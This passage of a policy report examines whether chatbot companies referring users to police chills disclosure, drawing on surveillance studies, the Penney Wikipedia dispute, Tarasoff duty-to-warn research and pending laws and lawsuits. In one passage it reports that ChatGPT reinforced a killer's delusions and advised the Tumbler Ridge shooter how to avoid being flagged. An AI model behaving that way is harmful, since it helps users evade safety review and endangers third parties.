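The promises made about one more pupil in 13 willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health. After an unconditional promise, 72% of pupils would return, compared with 62% after a promise with exceptions. Even the promise with exceptions did better than no promise, which suggests that a chatbot company could explain when it calls the police without necessarily making users more guarded than they already are.

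That inference has weaknesses. The pupils were imagining an appointment, and many were probably more worried about their parents than the police. The doctor's promise may also have reassured them because doctors have a professional duty of confidentiality that chatbot companies don't have.

Reminders of government surveillance have less uniform effects. Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some participants that the US National Security Agency monitors people's online activity. She then showed all participants an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to respond. The reminder's effect depended on whether people thought others disagreed with them and whether they considered the surveillance justified. A private chat has no hostile audience of friends and relatives, so the result may not apply to someone telling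 ChatGPT about a divorce.

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked people how they would react to several hypothetical threats to their freedom online. People said government surveillance and legal threats addressed to them personally would deter them most. This fits the idea that a possible police referral worries users more than data collection by a company. But these were predictions, and someone who has just read about surveillance may expect to be more careful than they would be a week later.

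### When a machine listens and a person might read

When chatbot conversations are screened, a person may read what users tell the chatbot. In UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots because they know chatbots aren't human, and believe a chatbot won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. Human review weakens that belief, and a referral can affect the user's life.

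The overall chance of review is a poor measure of how much people should worry about being read. Suppose that employees read 1 in 10,000 conversations overall, but 1 in 10 of those where someone talks about hurting another person. A user could ask for recipes for years without an employee reading any of it, but employees would be 1,000 times as likely to read his confession of violent thoughts as an average conversation. If he understands this, he will keep quiet about the violent thoughts and talk about everything else as before. An experiment about hobbies would show no effect, and neither would a count of his messages.

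One study in medicine has directly measured how people respond to a combination of human and machine. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* found that people were most willing to disclose information to a doctor, less willing to disclose it to a doctor who used AI, and least willing to disclose it to an AI system alone. They were less forthcoming in psychiatry than in the other specialties, especially with the doctor who used AI. But a doctor is there to treat the patient, so people have much more reason to want her to know everything than they would with a reviewer.

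Knowing that a machine does part of the screening may not reassure people either. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes an experiment in which students thought up ideas for a theme park. Some believed that an AI system was monitoring and evaluating them, while a human research assistant did so for the others. Both groups received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. The students under AI surveillance criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. The researchers suggest that people don't trust an algorithm to take context into account.

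A novelist might likewise be happy to discuss a murder with a chatbot that simply answers her, but less happy if a classifier can mistake her plot for a real plan and ban her. Knowing that a person checks the flags could comfort her. Schlund and Zitek also found that people minded algorithmic monitoring less when its purpose was to help them improve. They cite a 2021 study in which people accepted behaviour tracking more readily when no human gave the feedback. People's reactions to a machine thus depend partly on whether it is there to help or judge them.

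The same may be true of human readers. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes a four-week study in which people confided in a chatbot that later introduced a mental health professional and shared participants' writing with that professional. Participants' disclosures to the chatbot stayed as deep as before. This is encouraging for features like OpenAI's trusted contact, where the reader's purpose is to get the user help. It is weaker evidence about police referrals, because the professional had no power to punish anyone. Lee also compared earlier weeks with later ones, so growing trust in the chatbot could have hidden a small loss of openness.

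People also adjust to readers they know. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36, and found that users subtly changed their behaviour because others could see their chats. This wasn't an experiment, and the likely readers were often friends, relatives or colleagues, who could bring up an embarrassing question in person. A reviewer at OpenAI won't do that, but can close the user's account.

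### Leaving out names or leaving out the problem

People who hold back don't always avoid a subject, and some studies suggest they can protect their privacy without giving up much. For *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews and passed the transcripts to researchers. One group couldn't edit its answers, a second could edit them freely, and a third received suggestions from an AI tool that highlighted identifying details.

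The tool's suggestions significantly reduced the identifying details, while the answers remained about as clear and relevant as those of the other groups. People who edited without help sometimes added new personal information. Participants tended to overshare even though a human researcher would receive what they wrote. So knowing that a person will read their answers doesn't make everyone guarded, at least when the reader is a researcher and the most sensitive thing to reveal is probably getting some help from ChatGPT in an interview.

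Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, found a similar preference for editing. They showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about people who learn how easily others could identify them from a post, and asked what would happen next. Most participants described moderate changes that kept the point of the post. But the participants were writing about fictional characters. Also, removing a name protects someone on an anonymous forum better than it protects a ChatGPT user whose account contains an email address.

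But this kind of editing could make threats harder to assess. If the man in the hypothetical case had written "someone I know" instead of mentioning his former business partner, the reviewer would have had less reason to think he meant a real person.

### Short studies and months of private use

Everyone in these experiments knew they were taking part in research. Even people whose chatbot promised to forget could reasonably assume that researchers might see their answers, and Cox and colleagues did store them. The experiments therefore compare people who feel watched with people who feel slightly less watched, which could make the effect of monitoring look smaller than it is. Researchers can't easily create a group that feels completely unobserved, because they normally need people's consent to study them.

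These experiments also often exclude the people with the most to hide. Kleinert and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who had mental health problems or was in psychotherapy. Such exclusions protect participants, but they leave out many of the users whose silence would matter most. Someone whose most sensitive disclosure is a broken friendship may not care who reads it.

Time could change the results in either direction. Users may forget a notice after a few days, or become more open as they get used to a chatbot. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients became more concerned with making a good impression over repeated conversations with an animated interviewer, but less so with a text-based system. That suggests guardedness might fade in ordinary chats. But a news story about an arrest could remind millions of users at once that someone might be reading,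 which a single laboratory session can't reproduce.

Small samples are a particular problem for studying rare disclosures. With 77 people per group, the 2014 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more in an average score. If a notice cut the share of users who mention suicidal thoughts from 10% to 8%, one in five people who would have mentioned them would keep quiet. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

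## What people did when surveillance or reporting duties became known

When many people learn from a news story or a new law that someone may be watching them or may report what they say, researchers can compare behaviour before and after. This is called a *natural experiment*, and it avoids the short sessions and small groups that limit laboratory work. Because nobody chose at random who would hear the news, something else might explain a change, so researchers also follow topics or places that the news should not have affected. For example, if reading about bombs falls by 25% in a month when reading about bridges falls by 15%, only the extra 10 percentage points might be due to the news.

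The best-studied case began on June 6, 2013, when the Guardian started publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other American internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so the change that month was in how much the public knew about it.

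### Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether news of surveillance made people avoid Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He took the terrorism keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and found 48 matching articles in English, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million.

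To check that the topics were sensitive, he had 415 internet users rate them from 1 to 5. When he asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, the average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of 3, so they leaned towards reading about it anyway.

Penney's model fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

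views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the news. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop, and β₃ measures the change in monthly growth.

War in Gaza distorted the totals. The article on Hamas had about 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel was fighting the group, compared with an average of about 72,000 in the other months. Views of the other 47 articles dropped by 693,617 in June 2013, or 24% of May's total. Their trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. With the Hamas article included, the immediate drop was over 30%, but the change in trend was not statistically significant. Penney had good reason to leave the article out, but his evidence for a lasting effect depends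 on that choice.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, so Penney compared several groups of articles:

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |
| Terrorism, without Hamas (47) | −24% | Yes |
| Terrorism, most sensitive topics (30) | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies (23) | −19% | No |
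| Infrastructure, such as bridges (34) | −2% | No |

Subtracting the general 15% leaves a drop of about 11 points for the most sensitive terrorism articles and 4 for articles about security agencies. Penney modelled each group separately, and a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another don't prove that the drops differ. The contrast was clearer after he corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's, with drops of 25% for terrorism and 7% for security agencies.

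### The argument over what caused the drop

Penney's work became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA. Penney was the foundation's expert. The US Justice Department, which was defending the NSA, hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review his analysis.

The most serious objection is that views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before PRISM became public (Salzberg, 2019, *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*). Two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon that April. A burst of interest in bombs just before the disclosures would tilt Penney's first trend line upwards, so the model would predict too many views in June and exaggerate the drop.

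In response, *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) showed that views of the four most sensitive articles all fitted Penney's theory, rising until June 2013 and falling afterwards. But those articles were about improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, which people might well look up after a bombing. Ammonium nitrate also exploded at a fertiliser plant in Texas two days after the Boston attack, and the article on it had 138,363 views that April. Penney replaced this figure with about 49,000, the average for March and May, and still found a drop in June.

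Salzberg (2019) objected in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that Penney shouldn't have replaced the April figure, because it was real. Penney had also tested March, April and May as possible turning points and concluded that June fitted best. Salzberg replied that none of these models included the bombing, so a better fit for June couldn't rule out the bombing as an explanation.

Some of Salzberg's other criticisms are weaker. He found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and only two in May. But an article can have its busiest month during a war in 2012 and still lose readers in June 2013. He also objected that only half of the monthly totals fell inside Penney's 95% confidence band. Such a band normally shows uncertainty about where the trend line lies, so many months can fall outside it without anything being wrong.

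The time of year better explains part of the drop. Wikimedia's own witness testified that use of English Wikipedia dips a little in summer, when students are away from school, and Salzberg also found a trough in the summer of 2012. Penney answered that his data covered more than a year on each side of the disclosures. Salzberg replied that Penney had made no use of this, because his model does not adjust for the season.

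People were also moving from computers to phones. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's careful method but noted that he had counted only desktop views. According to Salzberg, the mobile share of Wikipedia's traffic rose from about 12% to 32% during the study. If total readership had stayed the same, that shift alone would have cut desktop views by 23% (from 88 to 68 in every 100). This could help explain why views kept falling after June 2013, but it can't easily explain an abrupt drop in one month, because people switched gradually.

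Salzberg then extended the data to 2018, though he adjusted only roughly for phones and had no figures for a ten-month period. Views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their 2012 to 2014 levels, which makes a permanent chilling effect unlikely. A temporary drop of around 10% remains plausible, but the bombing and the summer holidays could explain some or all of it.

### Searching Google for sensitive terms

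*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), the main study of Google, dealt with some of these problems better. It collected weekly figures throughout 2013 for 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. The terms came from Google's 50 most popular searches of the year, the Homeland Security list, and a list of embarrassing topics that volunteers had drawn up.

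The government's list contained harmless words such as "agriculture", so the researchers had nearly 6,000 people each rate one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government, or with a friend. Searches for terms with a high risk of government trouble fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and mostly outside the United States.

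The researchers controlled for news coverage of each topic and checked other periods for similar drops. These checks make a single event like the Boston bombing a less likely explanation than it is for Wikipedia. Some weaknesses remain:

- **The measure is relative.** Google Trends, the source of the data, scores a term's popularity from 0 to 100 as a share of all searches. If people search for "dirty bomb" as often as before while total searches grow by 5%, the score falls by about 5%.
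- **The popular terms may be a poor comparison.** A term that surged in late 2013 was more likely to be among the year's top searches. Sensitive terms could then seem to have fallen simply because the comparison terms had risen.
- **Google's reach varied.** In China it was not one of the top two search engines, and its share in South Korea was small, so the figures for those countries describe an unusual group of users.

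The estimated effect also changed as the researchers revised their work. Penney reports a 5% drop, half the figure in the April 2015 version. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a small decrease in the United States but not elsewhere, and criticised a report that Americans had "stopped" searching for forbidden words. Salzberg noted that an analysis in a 2017 version, which adjusted for more variables, appeared to find a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

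The drop may not have lasted either. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, Penney observed that searches returned to normal after a few months. Few people seem to have switched to a more private service. DuckDuckGo's traffic grew in 2013 but was still only 0.4% of Google's at the end of the year.

Chatbot users might react less strongly on average than people did in 2013, because far fewer of them may have heard that anyone is watching. The Snowden story was in the news around the world for months, while many American adults in DuckDuckGo's 2026 survey knew little about how companies handle chats.

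Chatbot users who know about the screening have more reason to hold back than Wikipedia readers had. Penney knew of no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for looking something up on Wikipedia, whereas police have arrested people over what they told ChatGPT. A chat can also reveal much more than a search. Reading about car bombs shows only an interest in the subject, but a man who tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt his brother has disclosed a motive and named a victim.

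### Therapists who must warn possible victims

Psychotherapy is a closer parallel to a company that reports its users. In the 1970s, California's highest court ruled in the Tarasoff case that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Other states adopted their own rules at different times, and only some required warnings.

In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used these differences to estimate how the laws affected homicide. He essentially compared the change in a state's homicide rate after it adopted a law with the change over the same years in states whose law stayed the same. This accounts for lasting differences between states, such as one always having been more violent, and for changes that affected the whole country.

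He found that mandatory duties to warn increased the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. If that rate counts killings per 100,000 people a year, as is usual, a state of 10 million people would have about 40 more killings each year. If he is right, the laws had the opposite of their intended effect.

Edwards suggests that patients may forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010) reposts the summary of his 2010 draft, which emphasises that therapists may instead avoid the patients most likely to be dangerous. The homicide rate alone can't show which happened. The difference matters for chatbots because patients who forgo treatment out of fear are like users who stop confiding, while therapists who avoid dangerous patients are like a company that bans difficult users or trains its chatbot to end conversations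 about violence.

Edwards reports that the result held up under different versions of his model and in falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Even so, 5% is a large effect for this mechanism. It means the law causes about one in 21 homicides in the states that have it. If treatment would have prevented half of the killings by people who went without it because of the law, those people would have to commit nearly one in ten of all homicides. That share seems high, because many patients may never have heard of the law.

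The comparison could also be wrong if states passed these laws when violence was already rising for local reasons. If a law's effect grows over time, states that adopted it early are also a misleading comparison for states that adopted it later, because the early adopters' homicide rates are still changing in response to the law.

It is also uncertain how closely therapists follow the wording of the law. The second *Tarasoff* ruling replaced a duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a review of court cases, describes an earlier analysis by Herbert, who doubted that this change meant much for clinical practice. If therapists largely ignore such differences, it is less plausible that mandatory laws had so large an effect.

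Under the traditional rule in American states, doctors aren't liable when a patient dies by suicide, but some states have made exceptions. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) compared those states with states that kept the rule, and its findings suggest that making psychiatrists liable may do more harm than good. This is more relevant to the lawsuits against OpenAI than to its police referrals, since it concerns what professionals do when they fear being sued.

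Even if Edwards is right about therapists, the same policy might not increase violence when a chatbot company adopts it. His explanation requires that people lose something that would have kept them from killing. Therapy might keep some people from killing, but a chatbot can also make a dangerous person worse. ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother, and it advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on how to avoid being flagged. If people like them stopped using chatbots, other people might be safer. The main loss would be to the much larger number of users who find it helpful to talk about their violent or suicidal thoughts and would never hurt anyone else.

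### What chatbot companies could measure

OpenAI could run a similar before-and-after study with its own records. On August 26, 2025, it told users that it might refer threats to the police. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 and the arrests later that year provide further dates to test. Some of the most useful records would be:

| Record | Change that would suggest people are holding back | Another possible cause |
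|---|---|---|
| Share of users who mention suicidal or violent thoughts | A fall, while other personal topics hold steady | A new chatbot model or classifier |
| Temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history | A rise, especially for sensitive subjects | The company makes the setting easier to find |
| Deleted chats and closed accounts | A rise within days of the news | A data breach or a price increase |
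| Downloads of models that run on a person's own computer | A rise that continues for months | The release of a better model |

Websites that distribute open models have the download figures, and chatbot companies have the other figures. The companies could publish weekly totals without releasing any conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which groups summaries of chats by subject, could count chats on common topics.

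Chance would be much less of a problem with OpenAI's data than in small laboratory studies. If the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning fell by 5%, the drop Penney gives for Google searches, OpenAI's October 2025 estimates imply about 60,000 fewer people a week. But OpenAI published those estimates two months after its announcement about the police, so readers would also need the figures for the weeks before August 26 to tell whether the number had already fallen.

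To make the periods comparable, OpenAI would have to run the same classifier on the chats it still had from before and after the announcement. If the news frightened some users into deleting old confessions, those would be missing from the earlier period, and the drop would look smaller than it was.

Because the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide began that same week, a drop in mentions of suicide afterwards could mean that people were afraid of the police or that they had decided ChatGPT was dangerous to confide in. Comparing countries could help separate the two explanations if, in some of them, the lawsuit received wide coverage but few people heard about the referrals.

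A fall in violent messages would be even harder to interpret, because the people who stopped sending them would include both would-be attackers and people who were only angry. Some users might also carry on in vaguer words that the classifier doesn't recognise, so they would appear to have stopped.

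## When a company should report a user: the law and the arguments

American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, but federal law lets them decide whether to tell the police when a user threatens to kill someone. Families of people killed in Tumbler Ridge are asking courts to recognise a duty to report such threats, and Canada's parliament is considering new rules for chatbots. Critics expect that stricter reporting duties would send police to many harmless people.

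### What American companies must and may report

Under a federal statute, Section 2258A, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, even if no child is in immediate danger. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement. The statute does not require companies to monitor users or search for such material, so a company that does neither may have little to report.

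Threats of violence fall under different rules. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law designed for services such as email, generally bars providers from disclosing what users write. An exception lets a provider give the authorities relevant messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, stress that the Act permits these disclosures but doesn't require them.

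| What the company finds or suspects | Its position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Apparent child sexual abuse material | Must report it |
| Possible abuse material it hasn't looked for | Need not search |
| An urgent threat to kill someone | May tell the police |
| A user in immediate danger of suicide | May tell the police |

OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases was therefore its own policy, since the emergency exception covers danger to anyone, including the user.

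Courts have not settled whether the Act applies to chatbots. OpenAI cited the Act when trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her ruling concerned court records, so it doesn't decide the question for every chatbot.

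If other courts go further and rule that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, companies could still report emergencies, but the Act would no longer limit what else they disclose. Users would depend more on other privacy laws and on the companies' own policies, which often allow broad disclosure. Anthropic's, for example, allow disclosure over serious harm to property as well as to people.

### How an order to search could backfire

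The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant, based on evidence about a particular person or place, to read someone's private messages. A company acting on its own initiative doesn't need one, so it can scan all its users' chats and give the police what it finds.

A government order to scan could change that:

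1. Congress requires companies to search every chat for threats.
2. Software flags a user whom nobody had suspected, and the company sends the chat to the police.
3. At trial, the user argues that the company was acting as the government's agent and searched his messages without a warrant.
4. If the judge agrees, prosecutors may be unable to use the chat, or other evidence that the police found because of it.

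The order could therefore help some of the people it was meant to catch. But a court might decide that the company was not an agent, or that the search was reasonable.

Strong government encouragement can have the same legal effect as an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require. The government had made clear that it wanted the tests done and wanted access to the results. Congress therefore might not avoid the problem by calling scanning voluntary if it also punished companies that declined. A duty to report only what a company already knows is legally safer, because the company still chooses whether to look.

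Human review also matters in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at them. Another appeals court had ruled the other way in a similar case in December 2020. Having a reviewer read a chat before the police do may therefore protect the prosecution's case as well as the user.

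### Rules in Europe, Canada and the American states

The European Union bars its member states from imposing a general duty to monitor users, but its duty to report threats is stronger than the American one. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service (one that stores information for its users) must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, and the European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't settle the question.

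The EU has separate rules on scanning messages between people for child sexual abuse. Such scanning needs an exemption from EU privacy law, and lawmakers first granted a temporary one in 2021. The Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022 that would have let authorities order scanning, but in November 2025 national governments backed a version that kept scanning voluntary. Neither set of rules clearly covers conversations with a chatbot.

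In Britain, the Online Safety Act imposes duties on services over illegal content and content harmful to children. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* tells British users that they can complain if they think the company's automated detection has gone beyond its terms, so they can challenge the scanning as well as a ban. OpenAI aims to review complaints within ten business days.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Companies would have no general duty to search for harmful content, but regulations could require them to use technology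 that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

The bill also leaves key details to regulations, so it is hard to predict how often companies would have to involve the police. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of issues undecided. A House of Commons committee was still examining the bill in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

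American states have focused on helping the user. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to crisis services. A similar California law took effect in January 2026, and from July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, though not how many were unnecessary. Neither law requires a company to call the police.

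Both laws cover "companion" chatbots, so companies may dispute whether they apply to general-purpose chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies seeking exemptions for some of their key products as more states write rules.

In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws and create a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Office of Senator Kim says another proposal, the CHAT Act 2.0, would require companies to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

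### Lawsuits over silence and over privacy

Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI comes from people who say it did too little. By early September 2026, the company faced more than 50 consumer harm lawsuits, including 30 new ones over Tumbler Ridge (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). British Columbia sued later that month. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation and demanded OpenAI's policies on reporting crimes, according to Daily Citizen's *OpenAI Could Have Stopped Mass Shooting, 7 New Lawsuits Allege* (2026).

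OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the motion, describes OpenAI's argument that it does not share a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. The company also says that ChatGPT tried to discourage the shooter, refusing her requests more than 1,800 times and suggesting professional help more than 500 times. The families could answer that so many refusals gave OpenAI plenty of warning.

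According to OpenAI, she eventually complained about the newer, more cautious ChatGPT and said she would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the stricter safeguards may just have led her to switch to other tools. A police referral, unlike a refusal or a ban, still matters after a user changes chatbots.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The widow of one victim argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

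Other users are suing because they object to people reading their chats. In a proposed class action from September, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Their complaint concerns outside reviewers, so winning might not restrict police referrals, but it could make a company more cautious about who reads flagged chats.

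Lawsuits over a failure to call the police put more pressure on a company than lawsuits over a mistaken call. A family can point to a death that reporting a chat might have prevented. Someone the police visit by mistake has a smaller loss to show and may never learn why the officers came. He may also have to prove more than an honest mistake, because the emergency exception depends on the company's good-faith belief.

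Invented figures show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a missed attack would cost a company $50 million in damages, a mistaken report would cost it $5,000, and reporting would remove its liability. Using the same formula as for medical thresholds, it saves money by reporting whenever the chance of an attack exceeds:

5,000 / (5,000 + 50,000,000) ≈ 0.01%

The company's threshold for reporting a user is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the user has a real plan. Someone who would accept four mistaken police visits for each real plan found would set the threshold at 20%, about 2,000 times as high. The company's threshold is so low because most of the harm from mistaken visits falls on the people visited.

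Some evidence comes from mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse material. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues, which found that companies' reports had quality problems and that police were overloaded. Written threats are usually more ambiguous than images, so police might need even longer to assess each report.

Liability could also lead companies to scan fewer chats if they are liable only for dangers they know about. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recognises this risk but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence, because companies now know that chatbot conversations can precede serious harm.

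### What each side wants

People who want more reporting emphasise what OpenAI already knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson, a law firm seeking clients among the victims, asks whether the company had considered the risk of not reporting, "or only the risk of over-reporting". BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that Canada's AI minister left a meeting with the company disappointed and that the justice minister threatened legislation. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed Bill C-34 but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

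OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting users partly by telling the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. It also wants flexibility in deciding what to report, since an attacker may never state the target, means and timing in a chat. That flexibility lets reviewers report a danger that a fixed rule would miss, but it also makes it harder to show that a decision was wrong.

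Civil-liberties advocates object to making a private company a go-between for users and the police. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would make companies overcautious. This could most affect people who write about violence without intending any.

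The Canadian think tank CIGI argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that companies would send the police many ambiguous reports because they lack context. It gives the example of Tumbler Ridge, where police knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. But these facts also support reporting her, since what the police knew might have shown how serious her chats were.

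### Whether a company is like a therapist

The argument for a legal duty relies heavily on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police that he should be confined. The police questioned him, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he later killed her.

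In 1976, California's highest court ruled that when therapists determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Under the state's current statute, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that have no such rule. The federal rule for AI companies that receive a threat is most like the laws in the 17 states that permit therapists to act.

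A chatbot company that refers a user to the police does roughly what Poddar's clinicians did, and in his case that wasn't enough. But warning the victim directly would often be harder for a company. The man in the hypothetical case mentioned a former business partner, whose name OpenAI might not know but the police could find out.

Clinicians disagree about the duty. The court's broad wording alarmed many mental health professionals, who doubted that they could predict violence and feared damaging patients' trust. Poddar's clinicians, however, broke his confidence before any court required it. Cheon and colleagues note that fear of forced treatment can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, which supports the concern about trust. The disputed study that linked mandatory duties to more homicides raises the possibility that people hide violent thoughts too.

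Lior argues that some obstacles to a duty to warn are smaller for AI companies because they don't owe users a therapist's professional duty of confidentiality, so a duty to warn would conflict less with their other obligations. This is legally sound, but people's willingness to confide also depends on how private they expect a conversation to be. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a therapist might stop confiding in it under such a duty, even if OpenAI never owed him confidentiality.

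Other differences weaken the comparison. A therapist has clinical training, knows the patient's history and can ask what the patient meant. OpenAI's reviewers are trained on its policies and can consult mental health experts, but they mostly work from a written record. They may have more of the user's own words than a therapist does, but no way to check whether they are true.

Therapists also see a small group of people who came for help, while OpenAI scans messages from more than 900 million users. Even if both are equally good at judging who is dangerous, a larger share of the company's warnings will be wrong, because dangerous people are rarer among its users.

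A narrow duty would avoid much of this problem by applying only after human reviewers have found a serious threat to an identifiable person. Darren Zhou's threats to kill his former girlfriend would probably qualify. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats from June 2025 might not, because public accounts of them mention a shopping mall but no particular person. The families who rely on *Tarasoff* may therefore need courts to extend it to threats against public places or groups.

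Courts would also have to decide what a company "knows". Lior discusses a lawsuit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, whose account Google's systems allegedly flagged 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Counting automatic flags as knowledge would require companies to act on thousands of false alarms, but counting only human review would let a company limit its liability by hiring fewer reviewers. A court could partly solve this by asking whether a reasonable company would have had someone read the chats after so many flags.

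### Proposals between silence and automatic reporting

Many proposals would keep referrals possible but limit the company's discretion. Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI with the conditions they think a justified referral should meet:

| Condition | Companies whose documents state it |
|---|---|
| Refer only over risks to life or physical safety | OpenAI |
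| Refer only when the danger is imminent | OpenAI |
| Refer only when the target is identifiable | None |
| Have a person decide | OpenAI |
| Publish the facts that decide a case | None |
| Tell the user after a referral | None |

The first two results for OpenAI depend on which document takes priority. Its safety announcement limits referrals to cases of imminent and credible risk of harm to others, while its privacy policy also allows the company to share information with governments to protect property. OpenAI could resolve the conflict by adding a sentence to the privacy policy. The study covers only published policies, so any of the companies could be stricter in practice.

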